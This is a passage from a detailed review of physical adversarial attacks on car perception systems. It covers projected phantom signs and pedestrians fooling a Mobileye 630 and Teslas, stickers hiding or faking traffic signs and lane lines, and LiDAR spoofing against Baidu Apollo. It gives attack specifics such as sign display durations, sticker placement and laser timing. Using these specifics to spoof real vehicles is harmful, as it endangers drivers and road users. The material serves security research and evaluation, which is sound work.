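| 0 to 4, 6 to 9, 27, 43, 150, 160, 170 and 200 | None |

The researchers conclude that the device classifies incorrect signs as similar real ones instead of ignoring them. Their results support this for only five of the 21 numbers. The device rejected fifteen others and correctly read the remaining one, 5. The five misreadings follow no obvious rule. The device changed the last digit of 69, 71 and 88 to zero, but it did not read 27 as 20 or 43 as 40. It is also hard to see why it read 180 as 110 but gave no reading for 170.

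A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of known speed limits, and reports its choice only when the match is good enough, could produce this sort of pattern. If so, the device checked whether the number resembled a limit on the list, but not whether that limit made sense for the street.

The drone test produced the same error outside the laboratory set-up. The team drove the Captur through a built-up area while a drone projected a speed limit sign. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues specify in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, the 2021 workshop version of the study, that the sign was projected onto a building. The display changed to 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 30. Neither version gives the number of attempts, so the test shows that the error can happen but not how often the attack succeeds.

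Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Securing Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems from Split-Second Phantom Attacks*, also got false notifications from the 630 with road signs embedded in an advertisement on a digital billboard. (This is the 2020 work that stopped the Tesla.)

### Mobileye's reply

In a conference call for Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye's executives said there was no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, because the device had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. They said "spoofing" should mean an input that a human wouldn't be expected to recognise as an attack. They added that sign recognition this good would also be enough for semi-autonomous vehicles, where other inputs such as GPS would conflict with a false sign.

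The journalist Jim Salter objected that no human driver would have accepted the sign, and that comparing several inputs may not help much if several of them are weak. Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019) repeats the second objection almost word for word. Its title is badly misleading, because the device has no control over steering or brakes.

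Mobileye's definition is reasonable for a projection that stays on a wall long enough for the driver to see it and disregard the display, but much less so for a sign that lasts a tenth of a second. A driver who never saw the sign can't recognise it as an attack, so the shortest projections in the study would probably count as spoofing even by the company's definition. The point about GPS is stronger, since the 630 displayed a limit of 90 that a position and a map of speed limits could have shown to be wrong for that street.

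In *'Phantom’ menace endangers AV passengers, says study*, Spencer (2020) quotes Ben Nassi, then a PhD student in the research group, as saying "This is not a bug" and denying that poor code was to blame. Nassi was talking about phantoms in general and not replying to Mobileye, but both sides seem to agree that the software was doing what its developers built it to do. Mobileye took this to mean that there was nothing to fix, while the researchers took it to mean that an ordinary fix wouldn't help.

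Nassi and colleagues later described their tests of the 630 more carefully. In 2019 they wrote that an attacker could inject signs, "effectively remote controlling a targeted car". In the 2021 version, they wrote that the same experiments caused the device to issue false warnings, which is accurate.

### Speed limits in a lottery advertisement

If a camera ignores colour, an attacker can hide a sign in colours that no driver associates with signs. *bAdvertisement*, by three of the same researchers and a new co-author, tested this idea first on standard object detectors outside any car. A version of Faster R-CNN detected a traffic sign in a patch that differed from its grey background only in having less green. Two other detectors labelled people pictured in advertisements, one on a billboard and one on a bus, as real people. These single pictures illustrate a weakness but don't show how often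 the detectors make such mistakes.

The team then repeated the colour test on the 630 and got the same result. They also projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the device read them, so it evidently wasn't using the surroundings to judge whether a sign was real. Ignoring the surroundings can help, because branches often grow in front of real signs and a camera that rejected everything among foliage would miss some of those signs.

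For the road test, the researchers chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers looked a lot like speed limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30 because the 630 recognises a limit of 30 km/h but not one of 35. They fixed the printed advertisement to the back of a car, to imitate one on a bus, and followed that car in the Captur in a closed car park. The 630 displayed a limit of 30 km/h and, in a second scenario, 50 km/h.

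The 50 is the more interesting reading because the researchers hadn't added it. It was one of the lottery numbers in the original advertisement, which they only had to put in front of the camera. Ordinary printing was enough to produce a false speed limit. The device also accepted a speed limit attached to another vehicle.

The researchers conclude that such advertisements can make cars slow down or speed up, but their experiment doesn't show this because the 630 only informs the driver. They also don't report how many passes they made or how many failed.

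### Thirty attacks on four production cars

The 630 is one add-on device, and researchers knew much less about the sign readers that carmakers build into their cars. By 2024 they had published six sets of attacks that used printed patterns to hide a real sign from a detector or create a false one. Only two of the teams had tested their attacks on a commercial car. Each used one car and tried each attack only once.

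For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, under an agreement with the manufacturers, don't say which four they used. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

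On the cars, the team tested only hiding attacks, using stickers on a real stop sign or 25 mph sign. They reproduced three published methods. The cars' software is closed to outsiders, so they designed the stickers on two public detectors and then tried them on the cars, which is called a transfer attack. With five pairings of a car and a sign, this gave 30 combinations of method, detector and pairing. They drove past the sign three times for each combination, at no more than 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park in afternoon sun.

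All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers never hid the sign. In the other two, they hid it on all three drives, and both were stop-sign tests with the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers. The published rates also didn't predict which method would do best. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from the method with the lowest, 18.9%.

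Each combination was tested in only three drives. An attack that works half the time would still fail in all three drives one time in eight, so zero successes for a single combination is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. The 84 failures in 84 drives are stronger evidence.

The tests also support a smaller share of the market than the researchers claim. They calculate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure includes the sales of all five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that all of a brand's models have the same system. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19%.

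### A sign that stays in memory

The researchers think spatial memorization, their term for the sign memory described earlier, may be a major reason for the low success rate. The system remembers a sign until the car has passed the sign's stored position, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object after at most about three seconds without a new detection.

The researchers tested whether cars remembered a sign after it was gone. They showed a real sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time, even after 60 seconds. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, had lost it in every trial, even after 20 seconds. In effect, the researchers had made three production cars display a speed limit from a sign that was no longer there, without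 using a projector or special pattern.

Most papers report an attack's average success rate over frames, which can be misleading if the system needs only one good frame to store a sign. Suppose a camera captures five frames of a stop sign during the approach, and a sticker hides the sign in every frame except the third. The average success rate is 80%, but the attack fails because the system stores the sign at frame 3 and displays it all the way to the junction. Now suppose there is no stop sign, and a poster produces a false one in frame 3 only. The average is just 20%, but the attack succeeds because the system stores the false sign and displays it in the same way.

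If an attack has the same chance $x$ of working in each of $m$ frames, and the frames are independent, the chances of hiding a real sign and of creating a false one are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

When $x$ is 50% and there are five frames, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and creates a false one about 97% of the time.

The study's own formulas cover a whole approach. Let $d$ be the distance over which the detector can see the sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches, and let $f_i$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $i$. Let $v$ be the car's speed and $t$ the time the system needs to store a sign. The car then passes through $m = d/(vt)$ windows, each of which is one opportunity to store the sign. The two success rates, which the researchers call SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, are

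$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

For equal values of $f_i$, SysAA is never smaller than SysHA, because an attack that works in every window has also worked in at least one. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the windows are independent, which they probably aren't, because the same pattern is in front of the same detector throughout. If the attack always succeeded in every window or failed in every window, both rates would equal $x$. Real approaches presumably fall between that case and full independence.

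The formulas also imply that some stickers that failed in the car park might do better on a road, because a slow car passes through more windows and the sticker has to work in all of them. For example, if the system can detect a sign from 30 metres, the storage time is one second, and a sticker works in 80% of windows, a car at 30 mph passes through about 2.2 windows and the sticker hides the sign 61% of the time. At 5 mph, the car passes through 13.4 windows and the sticker hides the sign 5% of the time.

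Many of the attacks probably failed because a pattern designed on one detector often has no effect on another. This is a simpler explanation than memory, which also doesn't explain which cars the attacks failed on. The car without memory still detected its stop sign in all six combinations, and the only successful attacks were on a car that remembered stop signs for at least a minute. The scoring may have had an effect similar to memory on the car without it, since a stop sign that appeared on the display at any time before the car passed it seems to have counted as a failed attack.

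Memory matters most in interpreting the earlier papers. The researchers printed the three kinds of sticker and tested them outdoors against the detectors that the stickers' original designers had used. Averaged over frames, the stickers hid a stop sign 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of the time. With the memory formula, the rates fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%.

The second of these methods also has a version that creates a false sign. Averaged over frames, the hiding version looked about three times as successful as the creating version. With memory included, the creating version was more successful, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. Against detectors that the attack's designers hadn't used, the rates were 64.2% for creating and 12.4% for hiding.

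Memory also reduces the need for a sophisticated false sign. One refinement raised a creating attack's frame average by 22 percentage points, but the simpler version already reached 98.2% with the memory formula, so the refinement could add little. All these figures come from academic detectors combined with a rule for memory, and the researchers didn't try the creating attacks on the four cars.

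### Generated pictures that cars read as signs

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to create attacks on production cars. Two of them had worked on the four-car study. They used a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description, to make pictures that look to people like graffiti or a logo but that a detector identifies as a particular sign. In one example, a ghost replaces the word "STOP". The method repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise the detector's score for the chosen sign, while a second model measures how well the picture still matches the description. Without this check, the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture.

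The researchers tested two cars from unnamed leading brands. Because one car doesn't recognise stop signs, they used a picture of a 5 km/h limit sign for one car and a "Children Crossing" sign for the other. They placed each picture either directly in front of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays, and the false sign appeared in 97% of runs. Ten runs for each position and car would make 40, so apparently only about one failed.

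This 97% isn't directly comparable with the 6.7% in the four-car study, because the task, the patterns and the tested signs were all different. The contrast fits the prediction that memory favours false signs, but memory isn't the only explanation, because these pictures also worked on other detectors much better than older patterns had. In a digital test, an older false stop sign succeeded in 98.6% of images on the detector used to design it, but in no more than about 20% on any of seven others. The new picture's rates on the same eight detectors ranged from 42% to 100%. Ma and colleagues say they don't yet understand why the new pictures carry over better.

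Ma and colleagues also filmed printed pictures of signs outdoors, from up to 30 metres away, and ran the footage through a detector. The detector reported the 5 km/h sign in at least 96.6% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. It reported the stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. They argue that a car with spatial memory could still display the false stop sign every time at night. The formula supports this, provided the detector always reports the sign along one stretch of the approach.

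It is less clear that drivers would overlook such a picture. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real sign in various images. Only 21% said yes for the generated pictures, compared with 90% for real signs. But only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so most found them out of place. Still, because most people saw no sign in the pictures, the result weakens Mobileye's old defence that the camera had simply accepted an image of a street sign.

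In a further test, the team removed one feature of a stop sign at a time. People depended most on the wording, and only 19% recognised the sign without it. The detector depended most on the shape. It reported a stop sign in 82% of images without the wording, but in 62% of those without the usual shape. The 630 had also rejected every sign with the wrong outline but, unlike this detector, was unaffected by colour.

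### What a dashboard reading proves

A false sign on the display proves that the error got through detection and any filtering in the recognition system, which a detector's output on a laptop can't prove. It doesn't prove that speed control uses the reading, and the 630 has no speed control. In a car with a built-in sign reader, the speed control might use the same reading, require more evidence, or rely on a map, and an outside tester can't tell which from the display.

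In the four-car study, every car that recognised speed limits displayed a new limit only when half of the car had passed the sign, because the limit begins there. A blank display therefore doesn't prove that the camera has missed a false sign, and a car could in principle begin to slow before the displayed limit changes.

A simulation by Ma and colleagues shows that a system can recognise a false stop sign without the car stopping. Their picture made a simulated car stop in all ten runs, while three older kinds of false stop sign never did. The detector could recognise some of the older patterns, but only at short range. In outdoor footage, it detected one of them from about 15 metres, compared with 30 for the new picture. The researchers think this shorter range left the simulated car too little time to react. On a real dashboard with spatial memory, a pattern detected only at the last moment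 could still have counted as a successful attack.

A false reading from a system that can only warn can change the car's movement only through the driver, and none of these experiments measured how drivers respond. Few people would accelerate to 90 km/h on the narrow university street used in the drone test because of a number on a display. A false 50 where the limit is 30 seems more dangerous, especially on an unfamiliar road, and the lottery advertisement produced a reading of that kind. The driver may still notice the error, but a feature that acts on signs by itself removes that check.

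## Road tests of production cars that brake, change speed or steer

In 2019 and 2020, three teams published tests on Teslas in which the car's own software controlled the speed or steering. Nassi and colleagues made a Model X brake for a projected pedestrian and for a stop sign in an advertisement. The security company McAfee altered a real speed limit sign, and two cars sped up. Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, used stickers to create a false lane marking on a road, and a Model S followed it into the oncoming lane.

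### A projected pedestrian

Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards the picture with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car had Tesla's HW 2.5 Autopilot hardware, with a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Its dashboard showed a person ahead, and the car braked by itself to 14 mph. The researchers describe only one drive, so the test doesn't show how often the car would brake for a projection.

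Press accounts made the result sound more dramatic. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a 2020 Wired article, describes the Tesla stopping for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The researchers report that the car slowed by 4 mph, and they don't say the pedestrian appeared only briefly.

It isn't clear why the car didn't stop. From 18 mph it could have done so in about 6.5 metres at 5 m/s², the rate above which braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre under the United Nations regulation. Slowing to 14 mph takes only about a third of a second at that rate. The 14 mph reading comes from a later snapshot of the dashboard, so the car may have slowed further afterwards, or the driver may have stepped in. The researchers point out that a car's headlights wash out the details of a picture projected in front of it, so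 the detector could also have lost the pedestrian as the car came closer.

A slowdown of this size would pose little danger to a following car. At 18 mph, a car one second behind has a gap of 8 metres. The Tesla slowed by 1.8 m/s, so if the driver behind braked the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap would shrink by about 2.7 metres. If the Tesla had stopped completely, the same delay would have required 12 metres, and the following car would have hit it.

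### How long the Tesla needed to see a stop sign

To hide a sign in an advertisement, the team first had to find out how briefly it could appear and still be detected. They played videos to the stationary Model X on a white screen two metres in front of it. In each video a stop sign appeared for a fixed number of frames, from one to 24, at 24 frames a second. For each duration they calculated the share of appearances that the car detected. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

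The team placed the sign at a different point in each second of video so that the result wouldn't depend on timing. A longer sign fits into fewer positions, so the design implies that a one-frame sign appeared 24 times, a 500 ms sign 13 times and a one-second sign once. If the team played each video once, the 100% detection rate above 416 ms is based on 105 appearances, which makes it fairly solid. For 500 ms alone, 13 detections out of 13 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

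These conditions made detection easier than it is on the road, where a billboard is further away, the car is moving, and the camera's view contains many other objects. Because the car was parked, the test also recorded only whether it detected the sign, not whether it would brake.

The Tesla needed roughly three times as long as the Mobileye 630 to detect a phantom. At 60 km/h, it would travel almost seven metres in that time. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* attributes such delays to a threshold that prevents false alarms from things like dirt on the lens. That would make sense for a car that acts on what it detects, since a false reading can do more harm in such a car than on a display.

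### A stop sign in an advertisement

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe the test that followed, with the car moving. They took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, inserted a stop sign for 500 ms and played the result on a 42-inch television on a closed campus road. The television stood in for a digital billboard because the team did not intend to hack a real one. This time the Model X had HW 3, then the newest Autopilot hardware. The researchers engaged Autopilot at the start of the road. When the stop sign appeared in the upper left corner of the screen, the car identified it and stopped in the middle of the road.

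A person looking at the screen can see a stop sign that appears for half a second. The attack depends on where the sign appears as well as how long it stays there, and the team wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of a frame least likely to attract attention. The test drive doesn't show whether an ordinary driver would have missed the sign.

The Tesla may also have reacted to the screen itself, a solid object that the paper places "in the middle of the road". That could mean in the car's lane, where the screen would have been a real obstacle, or only halfway along the road. The sign is the more likely cause, because the dashboard showed a stop sign. A drive past the same screen with the original advertisement would have distinguished between the two causes, but the demo paper reports no such drive.

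The project page of Nassi and colleagues says that the car stopped for a stop sign that lasted 125 ms, but the demo paper gives 500 ms. The longer figure is almost certainly closer to the truth. The demo paper says that the sign filled nine consecutive frames, which would last 125 ms only at 72 frames a second, far faster than an ordinary advertisement runs. The Wired article and Kaspersky both give an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device and about 0.4 seconds for the Tesla, so the project page probably gives the Mobileye figure for the wrong demonstration.

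The 500 ms figure is probably slightly off too, because nine frames last that long only at 18 frames a second, an unusual rate for video. At the more usual 24 or 30, they last 375 or 300 ms, so the sign may have been shown for a little less than the 416 ms above which the car always detected it in the stationary test. The two results are consistent, because a car that always detects a sign shown for more than 416 ms can sometimes detect one shown for less. For the same reason, the stationary result doesn't rule out that a 125 ms sign could stop the car.

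### Whether the camera overruled the other sensors

In the demo paper, the Ben-Gurion team concludes from these tests that when the Model X's camera and depth sensors disagree, the car treats the phantom as real.

The stop sign gives this conclusion hardly any support, because radar has no way to contradict a sign on a solid screen.

The pedestrian is better evidence, since the camera reported a person where there was only flat road. Even so, the ultrasonic sensors may have played no part. Carmakers fit them mainly for parking, and they reach only a few metres, so they couldn't detect even a real pedestrian 20 metres away. Radar reaches much further but gets a weak echo from a person, so a sensible designer might give little weight to its failure to detect one. The software would then be treating the radar as uninformative about pedestrians rather than overruling it.

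Both designs produce the same braking. They would differ for a phantom lorry, because radar detects real lorries well and the lack of a radar detection should therefore count for more. According to the project page, the HW 2.5 car also took a projected car for a real one, which suggests that the camera could override the radar for vehicles too. However, the page gives no details of the test, such as the distance to the picture. The inference that a camera detection alone can slow the car seems right, but the "better safe than sorry" policy given as the reason is a guess, as the project page says.

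Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at Cruise, objected in the Wired article that LiDAR "doesn't care" about the image on a billboard, and that most truly autonomous cars would have been immune. The Ben-Gurion team hadn't tested any such car. Miller's argument works well for the projected pedestrian, provided the car gives enough weight to the LiDAR's result, but less well for his billboard example, because a car that obeys signs still needs a camera to read them.

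Tesla replied to the researchers by email that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver who has their hands on the wheel". Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people don't give the road their full attention while using Autopilot. Tesla is right that the driver is responsible at level 2. But in its reply Tesla didn't dispute that the car braked for things that weren't there. An attentive driver can shorten such braking but can't prevent it from starting.

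### A 35 that the car read as 85

McAfee's researchers used stickers to change how a camera read a real, correctly placed sign, so their test involved no phantom. Their *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work, which began with stickers that fooled an image classifier connected to a webcam. The team then tested the stickers against the cameras in a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's first Autopilot hardware, with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system, and both read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

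The researchers removed the stickers one by one to see when the attack failed. It still worked when only a short piece of black tape on the 3 remained. The webcam classifier had needed four stickers in specific places, so the commercial system was easier to fool than the laboratory one. The four-car tests of 2024 mostly found that commercial systems were harder to fool. The results may differ because McAfee could adjust its attack while testing it on the target car, while the later team designed its stickers elsewhere and then tested them against the cars.

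The misread sign affected the car's speed through two Tesla features. Speed Assist, introduced in 2014, determined the speed limit, and the adaptive cruise control could use that limit as its set speed. McAfee found this connection in an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes, then confirmed it in a car owned by one of its researchers. When the driver switched on cruise control after the camera had misread the sign, the set speed jumped to 85 mph and the car began to accelerate.

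The car never reached the target speed. McAfee states that its testers braked well before then, and Fortune (2020) also reports that the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says that both cars "sped up 50 miles" per hour, and Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers* makes the same claim in its title, but 50 mph is the difference between the two speed limits, not a measured change in speed.

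The attack also depended on the driver. According to McAfee, it seemed to work only when the driver first engaged cruise control with a double pull of the lever. A car already cruising at 35 mph would apparently have passed the altered sign without speeding up. An attacker would need a driver who switched on cruise control soon after passing the sign and then didn't react to a set speed of 85 mph.

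Acceleration also gives the driver more time to react than hard braking does. If the car gained 2 m/s every second, it would be doing about 44 mph after two seconds and would need 11 seconds to reach 85. Braking at 6 m/s² would slow it by 27 mph in the same two seconds. Adaptive cruise control would still keep its distance from any vehicle ahead, so the danger would come mostly from hazards it doesn't respond to, such as a sharp bend.

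McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Neither planned to fix the existing hardware, though Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled such cases. The attack failed when McAfee tried it on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye system, but McAfee calls this testing very limited. It also describes the whole project as "highly academic" and says a harmful attack is feasible but unlikely for now.

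The researchers wrote in their February 2020 report that they had started with stop signs but gave them up because modern vehicles didn't yet rely on them for functions such as braking. They added that the newest Teslas, which no longer had Mobileye cameras, didn't seem to read traffic signs at all. By that autumn, the Ben-Gurion team had published its test of a Tesla that stopped for a stop sign. Tesla had evidently added the ability in between, which meant that a false stop sign could now make the car brake.

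### A lane line made of stickers

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) examined the software of a Model S 75 with HW 2.5. The researchers had broken into the car's computer, so they could feed altered images to the lane detector and check its output. The final attack used only stickers on the road and didn't require this access.

The researchers first tried to make a real lane line disappear. The detector lost the line when they made enough changes around it, and physical patches on a road removed the left line from the car's display. But even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers concluded that a lane line was hard to hide unobtrusively, and suspected this was because Tesla had trained the detector on many broken and partly covered lines.

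That training could also make the opposite attack easier, because a detector that recognises a worn line from a few remaining fragments may also detect a line from fragments where there was never one. In a digital image, three tiny squares made the detector detect a lane line with high confidence. The software had a filter for false detections and checked some of the values for its internal map, but it did not reject the squares.

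The team then stuck small patches on the ground at a junction and drove towards them with Autosteer, Tesla's lane centering feature, on. The car treated the patches as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them left across the junction. There it treated the real left-hand line of its own lane as the right-hand one and drove into the oncoming lane. The report doesn't give the car's speed or the number of runs.

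In the later paper *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues from Keen Security Lab and two universities report the same outcome from extensive experiments on a Model S. Very unobtrusive markings could register as a lane and mislead the car in auto-steer mode. The title refers to the detector's sensitivity to faint lines, a strength that also made it vulnerable.

Lane lines, like traffic signs, are thus easier to fake than to hide. The lane detector had learned to recognize lines from very little paint, while a sign reader with spatial memory needs only one detection to store a false sign.

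The Keen report is more certain than the Ben-Gurion papers about what happened inside the car because it draws on an examination of the software. It describes lane recognition as a pure computer vision function and concludes from the experiment that the car based its driving decision on the camera's lane results alone. Radar could hardly have helped, since paint and stickers are both flat. The report recommends checking what the lane markings mean, so that a car that recognised the lane ahead as one for oncoming traffic could reject any line leading into it.

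Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* includes Tesla's response that the test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should be prepared to do so. The driver may not have long to react, though. A car travelling at 10 m/s crosses a 20-metre junction in two seconds, and may at first seem to be only drifting a little.

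### Braking, accelerating and steering compared

| Test | Car | What the camera saw | Feature in use | SAE level | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues, pedestrian | Model X, HW 2.5 | A projected pedestrian | Cruise control | 1, or 2 if the car was also steering | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
| Nassi and colleagues, stop sign | Model X, HW 3 | A false stop sign on a screen | Autopilot | 2 | Stopped |
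| McAfee | 2016 Model S and Model X, first Autopilot hardware | A real speed limit sign, altered | Cruise control with Speed Assist | 1 | Accelerated towards 85 mph until the tester braked |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Model S 75, HW 2.5 | A false lane line made of stickers | Autosteer | 2 | Steered into the oncoming lane |

The Ben-Gurion team treats its pedestrian test as an example of level 2, but cruise control by itself is level 1. The braking could also have come from AEB. The two recorded speeds don't show which system braked, because the time between them is unknown and the car could have braked hard or gently.

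The false stop sign appeared for the shortest time, half a second or less, but had the largest effect on speed. The car still came to a complete stop after the sign vanished, whereas the false pedestrian slowed it by only 4 mph. A stop sign applies until the car has obeyed it, so the planner has to keep it in memory even when a lorry blocks the view. A pedestrian can walk away, so the planner has less need to keep braking if the camera no longer detects anyone.

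A false lane line has to last longer than either, which is easy with stickers. McAfee's tape also stayed on the sign, but it seemed to affect the car only at the moment the driver engaged cruise control.

When a car wrongly accelerates or steers, the driver's natural reactions, braking and holding the wheel, are the right ones. But overriding the brakes when a car stops for a phantom means pressing the accelerator while the dashboard shows a pedestrian ahead, which few people would do without first checking that the road is clear. Tesla responded to both the Keen and Ben-Gurion tests by saying, in essence, that the driver can take over, but this seems least reassuring for false braking.

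None of the three teams measured how an unsuspecting driver would respond. Their testers had set up the attacks themselves and knew what to expect. The Ben-Gurion researchers warned in the Wired article that a car might swerve to avoid a phantom, but the Tesla tests they describe produced only braking.

### Teslas since 2020

Today's Teslas have different sensors and software from the test cars. Tesla began building cars without radar in 2021 and without ultrasonic sensors in 2022, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y, and relies on cameras instead. Its more advanced driving feature, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is level 2 because a driver must still supervise it. In 2024 Tesla released a version of FSD in which a neural network trained on video replaced much of the hand-written driving code.

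Without radar, a car has one fewer way to detect that a projected pedestrian isn't real. But radar didn't stop the Model X from braking in 2020, so removing it can't have made that result much worse. Removing radar also left attackers with one fewer sensor to target. The Wired article mentions a Chinese team that in 2016 used radio, sound and light to make a Tesla's sensors detect false objects and miss real ones.

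The software changes are harder to assess. Cameras can estimate depth from how a scene shifts as the car moves, and a picture flat on the road shifts differently from a person standing there. A network trained on video may or may not have learned to use that difference. There is also no reason to expect the 416 ms threshold to be the same, and it could now be higher or lower. The old results are good evidence about cars of that period and a reason to test newer ones.

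*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* lists one 2024 study that tested false signs on a Tesla. But the paper's own tests on four cars and the 2025 tests with generated pictures covered only the display, so neither shows whether a current car would stop for a false sign.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) measured how a Tesla moved. At the Mcity test track, the researchers sent the car, running FSD, at 20 mph towards either a dummy vehicle turning left across its path or a dummy child crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The dummies rode on platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases.

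These were solid objects, so braking for them was correct. The test therefore measures whether FSD misses real hazards, and a car that braked for every human shape, even a painted or projected one, could also have passed the pedestrian cases. To measure false alarms as well, testers would need to add runs on the same track with a flat picture in place of the dummy, which the car would pass by driving on.

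## Laser and radar phantoms in tests of self-driving software

A projected image of a pedestrian can't create a false object in LiDAR data, because the sensor measures only the distance to the wall or road the image falls on. To create one, an attacker has to make laser light reach the sensor at the wrong time or by the wrong route. Researchers have done both. In two studies from 2025, vehicles controlled by self-driving software stopped for obstacles that weren't there, one from 15 km/h and the other from 8 km/h.

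### How laser light becomes a false object

A LiDAR fires each pulse in a known direction. If the echo arrives after a time $\Delta t$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Each extra metre adds about 6.7 nanoseconds. The sensor records a point for the echo and moves on to the next direction.

A receiver that checks only for light of the right colour can't distinguish an echo from a pulse sent by another laser. It records a false point in the direction it is measuring at that moment, at a distance that depends on when the pulse arrived. An attacker who can predict the sensor's firing sequence can therefore choose where the false points appear.

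Older LiDARs fire in a fixed, repeating order, so an attacker can predict when each pulse will come. Many newer ones vary the timing at random. Some also appear to use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in pairs with a changing interval between them and reject echoes with the wrong interval. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with each other, but the features also make attacks harder.

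An attacker can create only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. An angle $\alpha$ covers a width of $2d\tan(\alpha/2)$ at distance $d$, so a laser that affects 8 degrees can create an object 0.7 metres wide five metres away. To look as wide as a car (1.8 metres), the object would have to be about 13 metres away.

Spoofing a LiDAR is harder when the car is moving. At 60 km/h, a car whose LiDAR scans ten times a second travels 1.7 metres between scans, so each false echo has to arrive about 11 nanoseconds earlier than in the previous scan for a false wall to seem fixed to the road. The attacker must also keep the laser on a small moving sensor, and at 100 metres an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target.

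### From false points to a false car in Apollo

Petit and colleagues showed in 2015 that replaying a LiDAR's own pulses from another position could create false points, but only further away than the attacker's device. In 2017 Shin and colleagues also created points closer than the attacker's device, up to ten in a single row. They used a stand-alone sensor, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). Neither team attacked a vehicle run by self-driving software.

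In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether Baidu's Apollo software would detect false LiDAR points as an obstacle. By improving on the 2017 attack, they could create about 100 points, 60 of them reliably. Because they worked indoors, they added the false points digitally to LiDAR data that Baidu had recorded on streets in Sunnyvale, California.

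The team's first attempts did not make Apollo report any false obstacles. They tried the recorded patterns as they were, then in 100 directions around the car, and then tried 100 random patterns of 160 points placed four to six metres away.

Apollo removed laser points outside the road, divided the area around the car into a grid and described each cell with eight numbers, such as its point count and greatest height. A neural network then estimated the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle. Apollo grouped cells with a probability above 0.5 and kept any group whose average confidence score exceeded 0.1. An attacker therefore only had to produce cell values that the network associated with a car, without reproducing the car's shape.

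Cao and colleagues assumed the attacker had full access to the network. Within the limits of what the laser could do, they searched for ways to shift and reshape their recorded points so that the network would report a vehicle about five metres ahead. A standard optimization method succeeded only 30% of the time because it often got stuck on a pattern that no small change could improve. Sampling many starting positions raised the success rate to about 75%.

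That 75% is a detection rate on altered recordings for one version of the software, Apollo 2.5. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that parts of the method were specific to that version. The low confidence threshold of 0.1 fits the earlier argument that a car should react to weak evidence of an obstacle, although a network's score isn't necessarily an accurate probability.

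The team ran two cases in Apollo's simulator. In one, a moving car braked suddenly for the false vehicle. In the other, a car waiting at a red light stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The laser had affected a real sensor, but the false vehicle was detected in edited data, and the car's responses were simulated.

### Newer lasers and newer sensors

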